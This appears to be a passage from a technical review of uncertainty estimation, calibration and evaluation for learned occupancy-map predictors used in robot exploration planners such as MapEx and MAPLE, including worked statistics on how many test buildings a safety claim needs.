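The simplest estimate is a single network's output, and whether that output behaves like a probability depends on the penalty used in training. In the closed-door example, the average squared and logarithmic penalties are both smallest at the true probability, q = 0.7. The average absolute penalty is 0.7(1 − q) + 0.3q = 0.7 − 0.4q, which is smallest at q = 1, so training with it pushes the network towards false certainty. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained U-Net with the logarithmic penalty, but trained LaMa with an absolute penalty plus terms that reward realistic-looking output. MapEx also uses LaMa, which may explain part of its overconfidence.

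Even with a suitable penalty, a single network's output does not show whether the input resembles the training data. In *Out-of-Distribution Semantic Occupancy Prediction* (2025), a model that was accurate on familiar street scenes often confidently labelled animals and rubbish bags as bicycles or motorcycles.

An ensemble adds a measure of disagreement. For one cell, the total uncertainty of the averaged prediction p̄ splits into two parts:

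p̄(1 − p̄) = average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + variance of pᵢ

The average on the right is the ambiguity within each network's prediction (often called aleatoric uncertainty), and the variance is the disagreement between networks (often called epistemic uncertainty). In the MapEx illustration, one cell had predictions of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, and another had 0.6 three times. Both have a total of 0.24. The first cell's total is 0.11 ambiguity and 0.13 disagreement, while the second's is all ambiguity.

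Disagreement among the networks doesn't reveal errors they all share. Suppose the networks' errors average zero over many cells and have variance σ², and the errors of any two networks have correlation ρ. The variance among N networks is on average σ²(1 − ρ), while the error of their mean has variance σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/N]. If a typical error is 0.3 and the correlation is 0.75, four networks differ from their mean by only about 0.15, but the mean itself is typically wrong by 0.27. Adding networks barely helps, because the shared part of the error stays at 0.26.

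Ensemble members are likely to make highly correlated errors because they usually have much in common. *Uncertainty-driven Planner for Exploration and Navigation* (Georgakis, Bucher and colleagues, 2022) trained four map predictors that differ only in their random starting weights. MapEx's three networks all learned from one campus, so in a warehouse they can predict the same nonexistent offices between the racks, with almost no variance between their predictions.

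Ensembles also need a lot of computing resources, and the versions that need less share even more among their members. *PaSCo* (Cao, Dai and de Charette, 2023) is one network with several outputs. Each output completes a different scene in training, but in use they all complete altered copies of the same scene. The version tested on the SemanticKITTI driving data has 120 million parameters, compared with 111 million for a single-output version. But most of its layers serve every output, so a mistake in those layers can affect all of them.

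When a model generates several layouts, the spread among them gives another estimate of its uncertainty. The spread tends to be larger where there is less evidence. Achey and colleagues found more varied predictions at frontiers, where 71% of the space to be filled was unknown, than around the robot, where 59% was. But the samples are only as good as the training data, and a small number of them can miss a real possibility. If a layout has a 20% chance of appearing in each sample, four independent samples will all miss it 41% of the time (0.8⁴).

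A set of predictions can vary widely and still score poorly. Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared four separately trained copies of LaMa with four samples from each of three generative models. On the held-out dataset, the LaMa copies disagreed most, with a variance of 0.084 per cell against 0.043 to 0.061 for the generators. But their energy score, 0.149, was worse than those of all three generators and even U-Net's single map. The LaMa copies disagreed partly because their maps were poor. LaMa was also weaker than U-Net as a single model, so the result does not show that ensembles in general are worse than generators.

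A model can also include a separate class for unobserved space. *ContraMap* (Le and Zhi, 2026) takes points labelled free or occupied from one environment's sensor readings, scatters an equal number of random points labelled "uncertain" over the map, and trains a small classifier to distinguish the three groups by position. The real points outnumber the random ones where readings are dense, but areas without readings contain only random points, so the classifier labels them uncertain.

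Under simplifying assumptions, the probability of the uncertain class at a location is r / (r + s), where r is the density of random points and s is the density of real ones. With r = 1, a well-scanned spot with s = 9 gets 0.1 and a barely scanned one with s = 0.25 gets 0.8. Halving the number of random points changes these values to 0.05 and 0.67. The order stays the same, but the values depend on an arbitrary choice of how many random points to use, so Le and Zhi do not present them as calibrated probabilities. For tabletop scenes, they cut the random points to 2.5% of the real data because too many degraded the map.

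The method trained in 1.9 to 3.2 seconds on five building maps, while a Bayesian method, which tracks a probability distribution over the model's parameters, took 288 to 790 seconds. The two methods' ROC-AUC scores were within 0.006 of each other. However, the test points were a tenth of the same readings, so the scores measure how well the model fills in scanned areas. Le and Zhi assessed the uncertain class by inspecting pictures. The method's main limitation for navigation is that it does not estimate what the unobserved space contains, so a corridor that almost certainly continues and a room of unknown shape can both be classed as uncertain.

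### Calibration measured on driving scenes

Wang and colleagues tested the calibration of ten published models that predict 3D occupancy for autonomous driving. They used SemanticKITTI, which divides space into cubes (voxels) 0.2 m wide. Five models used lidar and five used camera images. When predicting whether a voxel was occupied at all, the camera models had an ECE of 4.85% to 6.45%. Four of the lidar models had an ECE of 0.67% to 1.64%, and the fifth gave no confidence for empty voxels. The lidar results are more relevant to an indoor robot with a lidar, although streets differ from buildings.

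They then tried several ways to correct the confidence of one camera model, VoxFormer. They measured its ECE and how well its confidence ranks its predictions by error. To measure the ranking, they discarded the least confident predictions one after another and tracked how fast the error among the rest fell. Discarding in random order would score 0%, and a perfect order 100%.

| Correction to VoxFormer | ECE | Ranking of mistakes |
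|---|---|---|
| None | 5.02% | 36.6% |
| One temperature | 2.28% | 33.6% |
| Temperature that depends on distance | 1.63% | 30.3% |
| RELIOCC, fitted to the finished model | 2.57% | 44.3% |

The distance-dependent temperature gave the best ECE and the worst ranking. RELIOCC, which learns a separate uncertainty value for each voxel, had slightly worse ECE than a single temperature but much better ranking. A planner that weighs risks against distance needs accurate probabilities, while a robot that only decides which predictions to distrust needs good ranking. A single temperature could not change the ranking with two classes. It probably did here because VoxFormer distinguishes about twenty classes.

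In *OCCUQ*, Heidrich, Beemelmanns and colleagues (2025) measured the ECE on clean camera images and on images with simulated faults, such as fog, snow or a missing camera. They compared their own method, feature density, with a single network and a five-network ensemble. Feature density records how the network's internal values are distributed on the training data, and treats a voxel as uncertain when its values lie far from those. They applied either one fixed temperature or one that changes with the uncertainty of the current scene.

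| Model | Temperature | ECE, clean images | ECE, faulty images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | None | 5.77% | 6.46% |
| Single network | Fixed | 2.80% | 3.50% |
| Five-network ensemble | None | 3.88% | 3.98% |
| Five-network ensemble | Fixed | 1.65% | 1.93% |
| Five-network ensemble | Varies | 1.54% | 1.73% |
| Feature density | Fixed | 2.84% | 3.52% |
| Feature density | Varies | 1.99% | 1.71% |

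With a varying temperature, feature density matched the ensemble on faulty images and was somewhat worse on clean ones, while using about a fifth of the memory and computing time. Heidrich and colleagues tuned the varying temperature on the clean validation images, so its results on clean images are probably a little optimistic. Feature density was better at telling faulty scenes from clean ones, with a ROC-AUC of 0.80 against 0.70 for the ensemble and 0.55 for the single network's confidence. When only the front camera was faulty and the methods had to locate the affected region, feature density scored only 0.58, close to chance.

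The single network's ECE rose by only 0.7 points on faulty images, although its IoU dropped from 0.328 to 0.242. A likely reason is that most voxels are empty and easy to predict. *α-OCC* (Su, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that 92.9% of SemanticKITTI's voxels are empty and only 0.007% belong to people. Its improved version of VoxFormer marked 20.7% of the voxels belonging to people as occupied, so about four-fifths of them were false free errors. Voxels belonging to people are so rare that these errors hardly affect an ECE pooled over the whole scene. Using conformal prediction to set a more cautious threshold for rare classes raised the share marked as occupied to 30%, but lowered the overall IoU from 45.9% to 44.4%.

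*VoxSAOR* (Duan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) limits the influence of empty space in another way, by computing the ECE separately for empty and non-empty voxels and averaging the two. By that measure the camera model SGN had an ECE of 23.1%, compared with 5.69% when Wang and colleagues pooled all voxels, although the two groups tested different versions of SGN. A high ECE by this measure doesn't prove bad calibration, because even a perfectly calibrated model can score badly when voxels are sorted by their true state. For example, if 100 voxels each have a 20% chance of being occupied, the model labels them all "free" with 80% confidence, and the label is wrong for all 20 occupied voxels.

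VoxSAOR trains two output layers on slightly distorted copies of the network's internal values and averages their predictions. This reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) from 22.1% to 19.7% on one of three models, but by less than 0.1 points on the other two. Those two small gains may be due to chance, since varying the number of output layers between one and four changed the ECE by up to 0.8 points with no steady trend.

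The most important division in map prediction is between visible and hidden space, and the ECE figures above pool the two. If 80% of voxels are visible with an ECE of 1%, 20% are hidden with an ECE of 20%, and the errors go in the same direction, the pooled ECE is 4.8%, about the same as VoxFormer's. The images in *Occupancy Learning with Spatiotemporal Memory* (2025) show higher estimated uncertainty in occluded and unobserved voxels, but they do not show whether the uncertainty is high enough.

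Separating visible voxels from hidden ones takes little extra work. The labelling software for *Humanoid-OmniOcc* (2026), a dataset for humanoid robots, traces a line from the sensor to each voxel that contains no lidar point. It labels the voxel unknown if an occupied voxel blocks the line, and free otherwise. Researchers could apply the same test to any benchmark and report separate ECEs for visible and hidden voxels.

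### Why calibrated cells do not give a calibrated path

Calibrated probabilities for individual cells are not enough to calculate the probability that a whole path is clear, because that also depends on how the cells' errors are correlated. If a path crosses ten cells and each has a 90% chance of being free, the path is clear with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, when the errors are independent. When the errors are fully correlated, as when all ten cells lie in one corridor that either exists or does not, the probability is 0.9. If exactly one of the ten cells contains a pillar, and each cell is equally likely to be the one, the probability is zero.

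The classical occupancy grid treats cells as independent, as *Finite-Sample Conformal Coverage Recovery via Fusion under Degraded Local Guarantees* (2026) points out. This ignores corridors and makes a path's estimated probability of being clear depend on cell size. If each cell is 90% likely to be free, the same path has a 0.35 probability of being clear when divided into 10 cells, 0.12 with 20 cells, and 0.015 with 40. *On The Evaluation of Collision Probability along a Path* (2023) shows more generally that, under independence, the estimated chance of a collision approaches 1 as the path is cut into finer pieces.

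*Lambda-Field* (2019) removes the dependence on cell size by storing a collision density λ for each cell instead of a probability. For cells of area A, the chance of at least one collision is 1 − exp(−A Σ λᵢ). If each cell covers 0.04 m², a path that crosses 58 cells with λ = 0.1 and one cell with λ = 2 has a collision probability of 0.27. Splitting each cell in two doesn't change this probability, because the total area stays the same. But the formula still adds up the risk cell by cell, so it cannot represent a corridor that is either entirely open or entirely absent.

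Whole sampled layouts capture the dependence between cells. The planner estimates the probability that a path is clear as the fraction of layouts in which every cell on the path is free. If nine of ten layouts show the uncertain corridor open and one shows solid wall, the estimate is 0.9. If ten layouts of the row with the pillar each put the pillar in a different cell, the estimate is 0, because the pillar blocks the path in every layout. The estimates differ even though each cell is free in nine of the ten layouts in both sets.

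This advantage disappears if the software merges the layouts before planning. Quilter and colleagues mark a cell as blocked when the share of sampled layouts that block it reaches a set threshold. At a threshold of 50%, the merged map would show a clear path in both examples, and at 10% it would show a blocked path in both. Merging is simpler and gives the planner a single map, but it brings back the problem of the ten separate probabilities.

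Georgakis and colleagues apply a similar idea to an ensemble. They take the highest occupancy probability along the path in each network's map, then average these values over the networks. Suppose one network gives cell 3 a probability of 1 and cell 7 a probability of 0, and another gives the reverse. The averaged map gives both cells a probability of 0.5, but each network predicts a blocked path, so the method correctly returns 1. However, taking the highest value within each network treats that network's errors as fully correlated. For the row with the pillar, a network that gives each cell a probability of 0.1 would yield a 10% risk for a path that is certainly blocked.

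Keeping the samples separate helped the planner slightly in the route test by Bhattacharjee and colleagues. With four samples, the planner found a route entirely on real floor in 83% of tasks, compared with 80% when they collapsed the same samples into one map. The gain comes from preserving how much the samples agree, which sets the planner's penalties. Checking complete paths in each layout might help more, but this test did not measure that.

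Checking complete paths requires many samples if the risk is small. If a path is blocked in 5% of matching buildings, it will be clear in all of four sampled layouts 81% of the time. To be 95% confident that the risk is below 1%, a planner needs about 300 layouts, all without a blockage, and the layouts must occur as often in the samples as in real buildings. If a generator draws a corridor in 95% of samples when only 70% of buildings have one, the estimated probability that a path through the corridor is clear will be about 0.95, however many samples it draws.

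A reliability diagram can test for this if each planned path counts as one event. The planner chooses paths in held-out buildings, and the researcher bins them by the share of predicted layouts in which each path was clear. The researcher then compares the predicted share for each bin with the share of its paths that were clear on the true floor plan. A building may provide only a few dozen distinct paths, compared with tens of thousands of cells, so this test needs many more buildings than a test of single cells.

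## Testing whether predictions help the robot navigate

A map predictor affects a robot only through the choices its planner makes. Suppose two frontiers, equally far away, would reveal 400 and 100 unknown cells. Predictor A estimates 900 and 200, and predictor B estimates 240 and 260. B has a smaller total error, 320 cells against 600, but only A sends the robot to the better frontier.

*Not All Errors Matter* (2026) compared prediction error with planning success for 55 world models, which predict how an environment will respond to a planner's actions. The rank correlation between total prediction error and planning success was only −0.25, but it was −0.84 when each error was weighted by its relevance to the planner's decision. Two models had total errors within 1% of each other, yet planning was perfect with one and succeeded 60 percentage points less often with the other. The experimenters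 added artificial errors to 48 of the 55 models, so the contrast is probably sharper than it would be among ordinary trained predictors.

Map predictors also need to be tested in navigation. Ong and Teo found that door information completely changed the predictions near doors, but they ran no navigation test. They argue that a predicted room can be useful even if its shape is wrong, because predicting that a room exists is enough to make the robot look behind the door. Only a test with a planner can confirm this.

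### Three measures of the task

The most direct measure is how far a simulated robot drives, exploring a building from a fixed start, before it has observed 90% of the map. This is a closed-loop test, in which the robot acts on its predictions and its actions determine what it sees next. The distance reflects the combined effect of all the robot's decisions, but it does not show which ones were bad.

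One-step decision regret examines a single decision. The researcher stops the robot at a saved partial map, lets the planner choose a frontier, and then uses the ground-truth map to work out what each frontier was really worth. Aladum and Ahmed define a frontier's true score as the number of unknown cells the sensor would observe from it, divided by the length of the shortest path to it. Then

regret = 1 − (true score of the chosen frontier) / (best true score available).

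If three frontiers are worth 40, 30 and 10 cells per metre and the planner picks the one worth 30, its regret is 25%. As with the cell scores, every method is tested on the same saved maps.

Ho and colleagues proposed a path test, which measures whether the predicted map is good enough to plan with. After the robot has explored for a while, a standard shortest-path search plans a route on the predicted map from a start to a random goal. The test fails if the route crosses a cell that is occupied in the ground-truth map or if the search finds no route. A cell wrongly predicted to be free causes a failure if it lies on the route, and so does a cell wrongly predicted to be occupied if it closes the only doorway. The success rate combines these two kinds of failure, although they have very different consequences for a robot. Bhattacharjee and colleagues counted missing routes and unsafe routes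 separately, which is more informative. Neither test lets the robot drive the route and replan when it sees an obstacle, so a failure does not necessarily mean the robot would collide with something.

### MapEx's own test

Ho and colleagues tested MapEx on 10 held-out KTH plans, starting from the four corners of each, for 40 runs of 1,000 time steps per method. For the path test, they drew 100 random goals per map. They compared MapEx with the nearest-frontier rule and with two planners that use predictions in other ways. IG-Hector goes where the sensor should cover the most new area according to the predicted map. UPEN, the ensemble planner by Georgakis and colleagues, favors paths over cells where its networks' predictions differ. The table gives MapEx's relative advantage over each method, averaged over the length of the run.

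| MapEx compared with | Coverage | IoU of predicted map | Path test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest frontier | +33.3% | +22.9% | +20.1% |
| UPEN | +16.2% | +9.9% | +9.6% |
| IG-Hector | +15.5% | +12.3% | +11.1% |

Ho and colleagues also changed parts of MapEx's frontier score to find out which ones mattered. One version added up the variance within 5 m of a frontier without casting rays to check what the lidar could see, and it explored poorly. A second version ignored the predictions when choosing frontiers. It cast rays over the observed map only, treated unknown space as open, and counted the cells the rays reached. The full MapEx did best, but Ho and colleagues describe the second version as competitive. Much of MapEx's lead over the nearest-frontier rule may therefore come from estimating how much the lidar will see, which a planner can do without a predictor.

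Baek, Moon and colleagues (2025), several of whom also worked on MapEx, measured this in *PIPE Planner*. They ran each planner from 25 starting points on each of seven KTH floor plans. One of the planners was NBV-2D, which scores frontiers by casting rays over the observed map and dividing by distance. They summed the IoU of each planner's map over time, so a higher total means faster exploration. For planners without a predictor, they completed the observed maps afterwards to make the scores comparable.

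| Planner | Chooses frontiers with predictions | Small maps | Medium maps | Large maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest frontier | No | 245 | 483 | 971 |
| NBV-2D | No | 296 | 583 | 1,209 |
| MapEx | Yes | 291 | 607 | 1,278 |
| PIPE | Yes | 327 | 648 | 1,338 |

NBV-2D, which uses no predictions, achieved about 80% of MapEx's gain over the nearest-frontier rule on the medium and large maps, and it did slightly better than MapEx on the small maps.

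Predictions seem to matter more when a planner looks further ahead. PIPE adds up what the lidar would see along the whole path to a frontier, while NBV-2D considers only the view at the end. Baek and colleagues also tested a whole-path planner without predictions. On the medium maps, it failed to reach an IoU of 95% within the time limit in 51% of runs, while PIPE never failed. They explain that rays cast over the observed map pass through walls the robot has not seen, so the planner overestimates what the lidar will see, and these errors accumulate along a path. PIPE also weights cells by the disagreement between networks, so predicted walls may not account for the whole difference.

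### The MAPLE study

In the tests above, the planners often differed in several ways at once. In their October 2026 study, Aladum and Ahmed gave every method the same frontiers and travel cost, so the methods could differ only in how they estimated what each frontier would reveal. They compared MAPLE, MapEx, IG-Hector and the nearest-frontier rule on the 20 maps they had used for the cell scores. Ten were KTH plans held out from MapEx's training, and real robots had built the other ten. Each method made 240 runs, with four starts per map and sensor ranges of 5, 10 and 20 m.

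MapEx led on three of the four cell scores on the KTH plans at every range, but the methods ranked differently when judged by the decisions they led to. Aladum and Ahmed measured regret in 18 conditions, one for each combination of two groups of maps, three ranges and three stages of exploration. MAPLE had the lowest regret in 12 conditions and MapEx in the other six, most of which were at 20 m.

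| Method | Average one-step regret |
|---|---|
| MAPLE (untrained) | 14.5% |
| MapEx (trained) | 19.2% |
| IG-Hector (trained) | 27.4% |
| Nearest frontier | 28.5% |

The gap was widest on the KTH plans at a range of 5 m, where MAPLE's regret was 4–7% and MapEx's was 24–28%. With a short-range sensor, each decision depends more on space the robot has not seen. Many confidence intervals for single conditions overlap, so the average and the 5 m results are more reliable than the count of 12 out of 18.

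Results for travel to 90% coverage were similar. MAPLE travelled 4–23% less than the nearest-frontier rule across all settings. On the KTH plans, it travelled 46% less than MapEx at 5 m, 18% less at 10 m and about the same distance at 20 m. The two were much closer on the robot-built maps. Together, these figures imply that MapEx did badly at short range, travelling at least roughly 40% farther at 5 m on the KTH plans than the nearest-frontier rule, which makes no predictions. Poor predictions do not explain this, because MapEx's ROC-AUC was slightly higher at 5 m (0.696) than at 20 m (0.678).

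This is mostly because of how MapEx combines its predictions. It casts rays over the mean map and sums variances, whereas MAPLE casts rays in each predicted layout, counts the unknown cells they would reveal, and averages the counts.

Suppose frontier A opens onto a room of 200 cells that all three networks predict to be free. Frontier B, equally far away, opens onto an alcove 10 cells wide and 3 deep, which two networks predict to be free and one predicts to be solid wall. The networks agree about the room, so its variance is zero and MapEx gives A a score of 0. Each alcove cell has a variance of 0.22, so B scores 30 × 0.22, or about 6.7, and the robot drives to the alcove. Averaging the cell counts over the three predicted layouts instead gives A 200 cells and B (30 + 30 + 10) / 3, or about 23, so the robot drives to the room. Real networks rarely agree exactly, so the effect is weaker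 in practice.

Aladum and Ahmed tested both ways of combining predictions with both predictors, using three predictions each. On the KTH plans at 5 m, evaluating each layout separately cut travel by 49.9% with MAPLE's predictions and by 47.9% with MapEx's. The benefit shrank at longer ranges and was weaker on the robot-built maps. In most conditions, changing the predictor made less difference than changing how the predictions were combined. The test changed both how predictions were merged and what quantity the planner adds up, so it does not separate their effects.

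Two further experiments varied the predictions. The first compared the full version of MAPLE with one that ignores the observed walls and predicts no better than chance. The version that ignores walls did not consistently drive farther, and on the KTH plans at 5 m the full version drove 9.5% farther. The second experiment varied the number of sampled layouts. On the KTH plans at 20 m, three layouts cut travel by 7.6% compared with one, and 32 layouts cut it by 10.7%, so a few layouts gave most of the benefit.

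### How a correct prediction can lengthen the route

Ericson and Jensfelt, working with Duberg, found in 2021 that predictions can make exploration worse, because a planner that has them puts off low-value places, such as unfinished corners, and leaves holes in the explored area. When Ericson and Jensfelt introduced their wall predictor in 2024, they cited this result as the reason for testing only how well it estimates the information gain at a frontier, meaning the number of unknown cells a scan there would reveal. They did not claim that their much better estimates would shorten a robot's route.

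For example, a robot stands in a corridor with a small alcove 2 m behind it and a large hall 20 m ahead. The alcove would reveal 20 cells and the hall 4,000. A planner without predictions treats all unknown space as open and estimates 4,000 cells for both, which is 2,000 cells per metre for the alcove and 200 for the hall. It therefore visits the alcove first and then the hall, driving 2 + 2 + 20 = 24 m. A planner with perfect predictions calculates only 10 cells per metre for the alcove, so it drives to the hall first and then returns for the alcove, which takes 20 + 20 + 2 = 42 m.

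Whether this is a mistake depends on the task. A robot with enough battery for only 20 m should go straight to the hall. *Information Gain Is Not All You Need* (Ericson, Pedro and Jensfelt, 2025) distinguishes such budget-limited exploration from exploration that must cover the whole building. If the robot must eventually see everything, the total gain is fixed, and the distance depends only on the order of the visits. Maximizing gain at each step is then the wrong objective, and better gain estimates only make the planner better at maximizing gain.

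They tested this in simulation in an office, a cave and a maze, with ten starts in each. The gain-maximizing planner used the true map to calculate what it would see, so its predictions were perfect. These are the average distances to complete exploration, in metres.

| Planner | Office | Cave | Maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest frontier | 1,893 | 1,854 | 1,378 |
| Maximum gain, perfect predictions | 2,330 | 2,313 | 1,514 |
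| Distance advantage | 1,578 | 1,652 | 1,250 |

The gain-maximizing planner drove 23% farther than the nearest-frontier rule in the office. Giving more weight to gain lengthened the route, and it did so more when the planner used the true gain than when it assumed that unknown space is open. Giving gain a negative weight, so that the robot prefers frontiers that reveal little, produced shorter routes than the nearest-frontier rule. Ericson and colleagues suggest that a low gain marks a dead end, which the robot should finish while it is close. During the runs, the gain-maximizing planner also left more than twice as many frontier cells open as the nearest-frontier rule, which meant extra travel at the end.

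Ericson and colleagues' own rule, distance advantage, uses predictions differently. It scores a frontier by its average distance from all other reachable places minus its distance from the robot, so the robot prefers isolated places nearby. Predictions did improve this rule, and most of the improvement came from predicting only about 0.5 m beyond the frontier. The rule also tolerated prediction errors. When they scattered obstacles about 1 m across through the office without including them in the prediction, the route grew by about 200 m. The same obstacles added about 150 m under the nearest-frontier rule, which uses no predictions, so the wrong predictions accounted for only about 50 m.

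The alcove example also shows a weakness in two of the task measures. A planner that visits the alcove first has a one-step regret of 95%, since it gains 10 cells per metre when 200 are available, yet its complete route is 18 m shorter. It also scores worse on travel to 90% coverage. The alcove holds only 0.5% of the cells, so a planner that skips it at first reaches 90% after 20 m instead of 24 m. The choice of coverage threshold probably explains part of the disagreement between the studies, because Aladum and Ahmed stopped counting at 90%, while Ericson and colleagues required complete coverage.

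Baek and colleagues' results on large maps show such a reversal. MapEx reached an IoU of 90% in fewer steps than NBV-2D (2,226 against 2,336) but took more steps to reach 95% (3,399 against 3,037). On the small maps the order changed in the opposite direction, so unfinished corners cannot be the only cause. It is safest to report how far the robot travels to reach several coverage levels, including one close to 100%.

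### Correcting the map while keeping the planner

Researchers can also measure the benefit of better predictions by correcting the planner's map without changing the planner. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Learned Occupancy in Autonomous Active Mapping with Observation-Gated Filtering*, did this for a simulated robot that maps three-dimensional scenes with a colour and depth camera. They used five scenes with five starts each and allowed 100 moves per run. The planner uses one occupancy map both to estimate what the robot will see and to avoid collisions. They ran the whole exploration with each of five versions of that map. They measured speed as the number of steps needed to reach 70% of the final coverage achieved with the learned map.

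| Map given to the planner | Final coverage | Steps to the 70% mark |
|---|---|---|
| Learned prediction | 0.846 | 31.6 |
| Observed surfaces only | 0.007 lower | 4.6 more |
| Learned, false occupied errors removed | 0.004 lower | 2.5 more |
| Learned, false free errors removed | 0.026 lower | 3.0 fewer |
| True map | 0.031 higher | 12.7 fewer |

Even the true map raised final coverage only slightly, although it made exploration much faster. Removing only one kind of error sometimes made the result worse. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a predicted surface that does not exist can, by luck, draw the robot towards a useful area, so correcting it sends the robot elsewhere. Such surfaces strongly influenced individual decisions, accounting for 53.5% and 35.0% of the expected gain at two viewpoints the planner chose.

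Removing the predictions had a small average effect, but the effect varied widely between starts. Planning on observed surfaces alone raised final coverage by 0.100 at starts where the learned map had led to coverage below 0.75, and lowered it by 0.050 where the learned map had led to more than 0.85. Part of this pattern may be luck, because Zhang and colleagues sorted the starts after seeing the results, and a run that went badly by chance will tend to go better when repeated.

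Zhang and colleagues then tried a simple fix on two starts where the planner had done badly. The software removed a predicted surface once at least two camera views had covered its location without measuring anything nearby. Final coverage rose from 0.309 to 0.472 on one start and from 0.836 to 0.958 on the other. However, the same map is used to prevent collisions, so removing a real obstacle that the camera failed to measure could open a route through it. They therefore recommend requiring stronger evidence before removing a surface from the collision check.

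### What these simulations leave out

In all of these exploration studies, the simulated robot knew its exact position. In MapEx, PIPE and MAPLE, its lidar was also free of noise. The robot-built maps in the MAPLE study have realistic layouts, but the robot that explored them was simulated. Aladum and Ahmed, and Baek and colleagues, leave trials on physical robots to future work.

Small errors in a robot's estimated position or heading can distort a partial map considerably. A 1° heading error shifts the far end of a 30 m corridor by about 0.52 m, which is about five cells and more than half the width of a doorway. When the robot returns from another direction, it may draw the same wall twice. A predictor trained only on clean floor plans has never been given such a map, and we cannot tell from the results above how it would respond.

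The simulations also leave out collisions. In the tests by Ericson and colleagues, the robot is a point that moves only through cells it has observed to be free, and the mapping software guarantees that those paths are clear. Wrongly predicting that a cell is free can lengthen the robot's route but cannot make it hit anything. The travel figures therefore provide no evidence about a robot that drives fast towards space it has only predicted to be free.

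Travel distance also does not include computing time. On the KTH plans, with a single processor core, MAPLE took a median of 4.0 s to choose a frontier and MapEx took 76.5 s. A robot driving at 0.5 m/s could cover 38 m in that time. With a laptop graphics card, MapEx's time fell to 2.65 s, so the delay depends on the robot's hardware.

Zhang and colleagues propose introducing these difficulties in stages. They would first add missing depth readings, range noise and position drift to the same scenes, with the same starts and planner, so that any change in the result comes from the added fault. They would then run trials with real sensors and onboard position estimates.

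### How many buildings a claim needs

Suppose a robot navigates 100 buildings without a failure, where a failure is any event the researcher has defined in advance, such as a collision or an unreached goal. If its true failure rate per building is p and the buildings are independent, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)^100. A rate of 10% would produce such a record only about 3 times in 100,000, so the test all but excludes it. A rate of 1% would produce it 37% of the time, so the test cannot exclude that. The usual limit is the rate at which a clean record has a 5% chance:

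(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

For n = 100, this gives p = 2.95%, so we can conclude only that the failure rate is below about 3%, with 95% confidence.

| Independent buildings, no failures | Failure rate is below (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

A single failure among the 100 buildings raises the limit to about 4.7%.

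Repeated runs in one building are not independent, because a layout that misleads the predictor from one start will often mislead it from another. If each building has m runs whose outcomes have correlation ρ, then n runs are equivalent to about n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. The path test by Ho and colleagues used 100 goals on each of 10 maps. If ρ were only 0.1, those 1,000 goals would be equivalent to about 92 independent ones, and a perfect score would put the upper bound on the failure rate at 3.2% instead of 0.3%.

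The same correction widens the intervals in the route test by Bhattacharjee and colleagues. They reported 95% intervals of 76.9–79.5% for routes planned on a single map and 82.1–84.4% for routes planned on several samples. These intervals treat the 4,000 tasks as independent, but the tasks came from 500 scenes, about eight per scene. If tasks in the same scene had a correlation of 0.5, the intervals would widen enough to meet at about 81%. However, both planners attempted the same tasks, so a task-by-task comparison would probably still favor planning on several samples.

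Comparisons between planners need enough buildings too. Let s be the standard deviation, across buildings, of the difference in travel between two planners, and let δ be the true average difference. A test at the usual 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it covers about 7.8 × (s/δ)² buildings. If s is 15%, detecting a 5% saving takes about 71 buildings, and ten buildings are enough to reliably detect only savings of about 13% or more. With that spread, ten KTH plans are enough to establish MAPLE's 46% advantage over MapEx at 5 m, but too few to show whether the difference of about 1% at 20 m is real.

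Public collections of floor plans are too small to support strong safety claims of this kind. Even if a researcher kept all 149 distinct KTH plans for testing and counted every floor as an independent building, zero failures would show only that the failure rate is below 2%.

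## How predictions degrade in unfamiliar environments

Most of the scores so far come from held-out plans on the same campus as the training plans. A predictor will probably make more errors in a hospital, a factory or a family home, where the rooms don't resemble those in any training plan. The number and kind of additional errors depend on how the new building differs from the training plans.

### What can change between training and use

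| Change | Example | Error to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Building type | An office-trained predictor in a warehouse | Both kinds: walls across open aisles, floor where shelves stand |
| Scale | Halls much wider than any training room | Mostly false occupied: the predicted far wall stands too close |
| Furniture and clutter | Training plans show only walls | False free where the furniture stands |
| Curved or slanted walls | A round lobby | Either kind, depending on which side the robot is on |
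| Longer sensor range | The sensor reaches past the edge of the predicted map | False free: the planner treats the space past the edge as open |
| Noise and position drift | The robot draws one wall twice | Both kinds |
| Closed doors | Every door in the training plans is open | False occupied: a whole room disappears |

Some of the false free errors around furniture result from the predictor's design. *P2 Explore* predicts only walls, so its map shows free space where there are desks the robot has not yet observed. This is accurate enough for choosing which room to visit next, but not for choosing a speed. The random obstacles in its training maps teach the network to ignore clutter in its input, but they are a rough substitute for real furniture, which often stands in long rows that look like walls.

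Any predictor that extends walls in straight lines makes errors on curved walls. If the wall has a radius of 20 m, its straight extension is about 0.6 m off after 5 m and 2.7 m off after 10 m. For a robot inside a round hall, the real wall curves in front of the predicted one, so the planner treats the strip between them as free. For a robot outside the hall, the predicted wall covers floor that is actually open.

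The effect can be mild over a whole building. *Mapping Beyond What You Can See* (Luperto, Amadelli et al., 2022) found that straight lines adequately describe Intel Lab, a public robot-built map with some curved walls, because most of its walls are perpendicular. MAPLE assumes right angles everywhere, yet Aladum and Ahmed found that its paths on that map were 12–32% shorter than those of the nearest-frontier rule. FR101 and Intel Lab are the two maps in their study that depart most from right angles. On FR101, MAPLE's paths were 8% longer at a range of 5 m and 5% longer at 10 m, but 26% shorter at 20 m.

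Closed doors are the change a robot is most likely to meet every day, and a network trained on plans with open doors has not learned to predict a room behind a closed one. Luperto and colleagues avoid this problem by giving their method the positions of the closed doors, which a camera could supply. The software divides the map into polygons by extending the lines of the observed walls across it. It starts each hidden room with the polygon behind the door and adds neighboring polygons, favoring large, regular shapes that fit against the known walls. The method uses no training buildings, so it cannot copy their layouts, but it assumes that each hidden room has exactly one door.

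### Why a network copies its training buildings

A network learns how often each layout occurs in its training set, so rare kinds of building have little influence on its predictions. Suppose the set has 99 offices for every warehouse, and the robot observes a long aisle without doors, which is 20 times as common in warehouses as in offices. The odds of a warehouse are then 20 to 99, or 17%, so the best prediction is still mostly an office. A second, independent clue of the same strength raises the probability of a warehouse to 80%.

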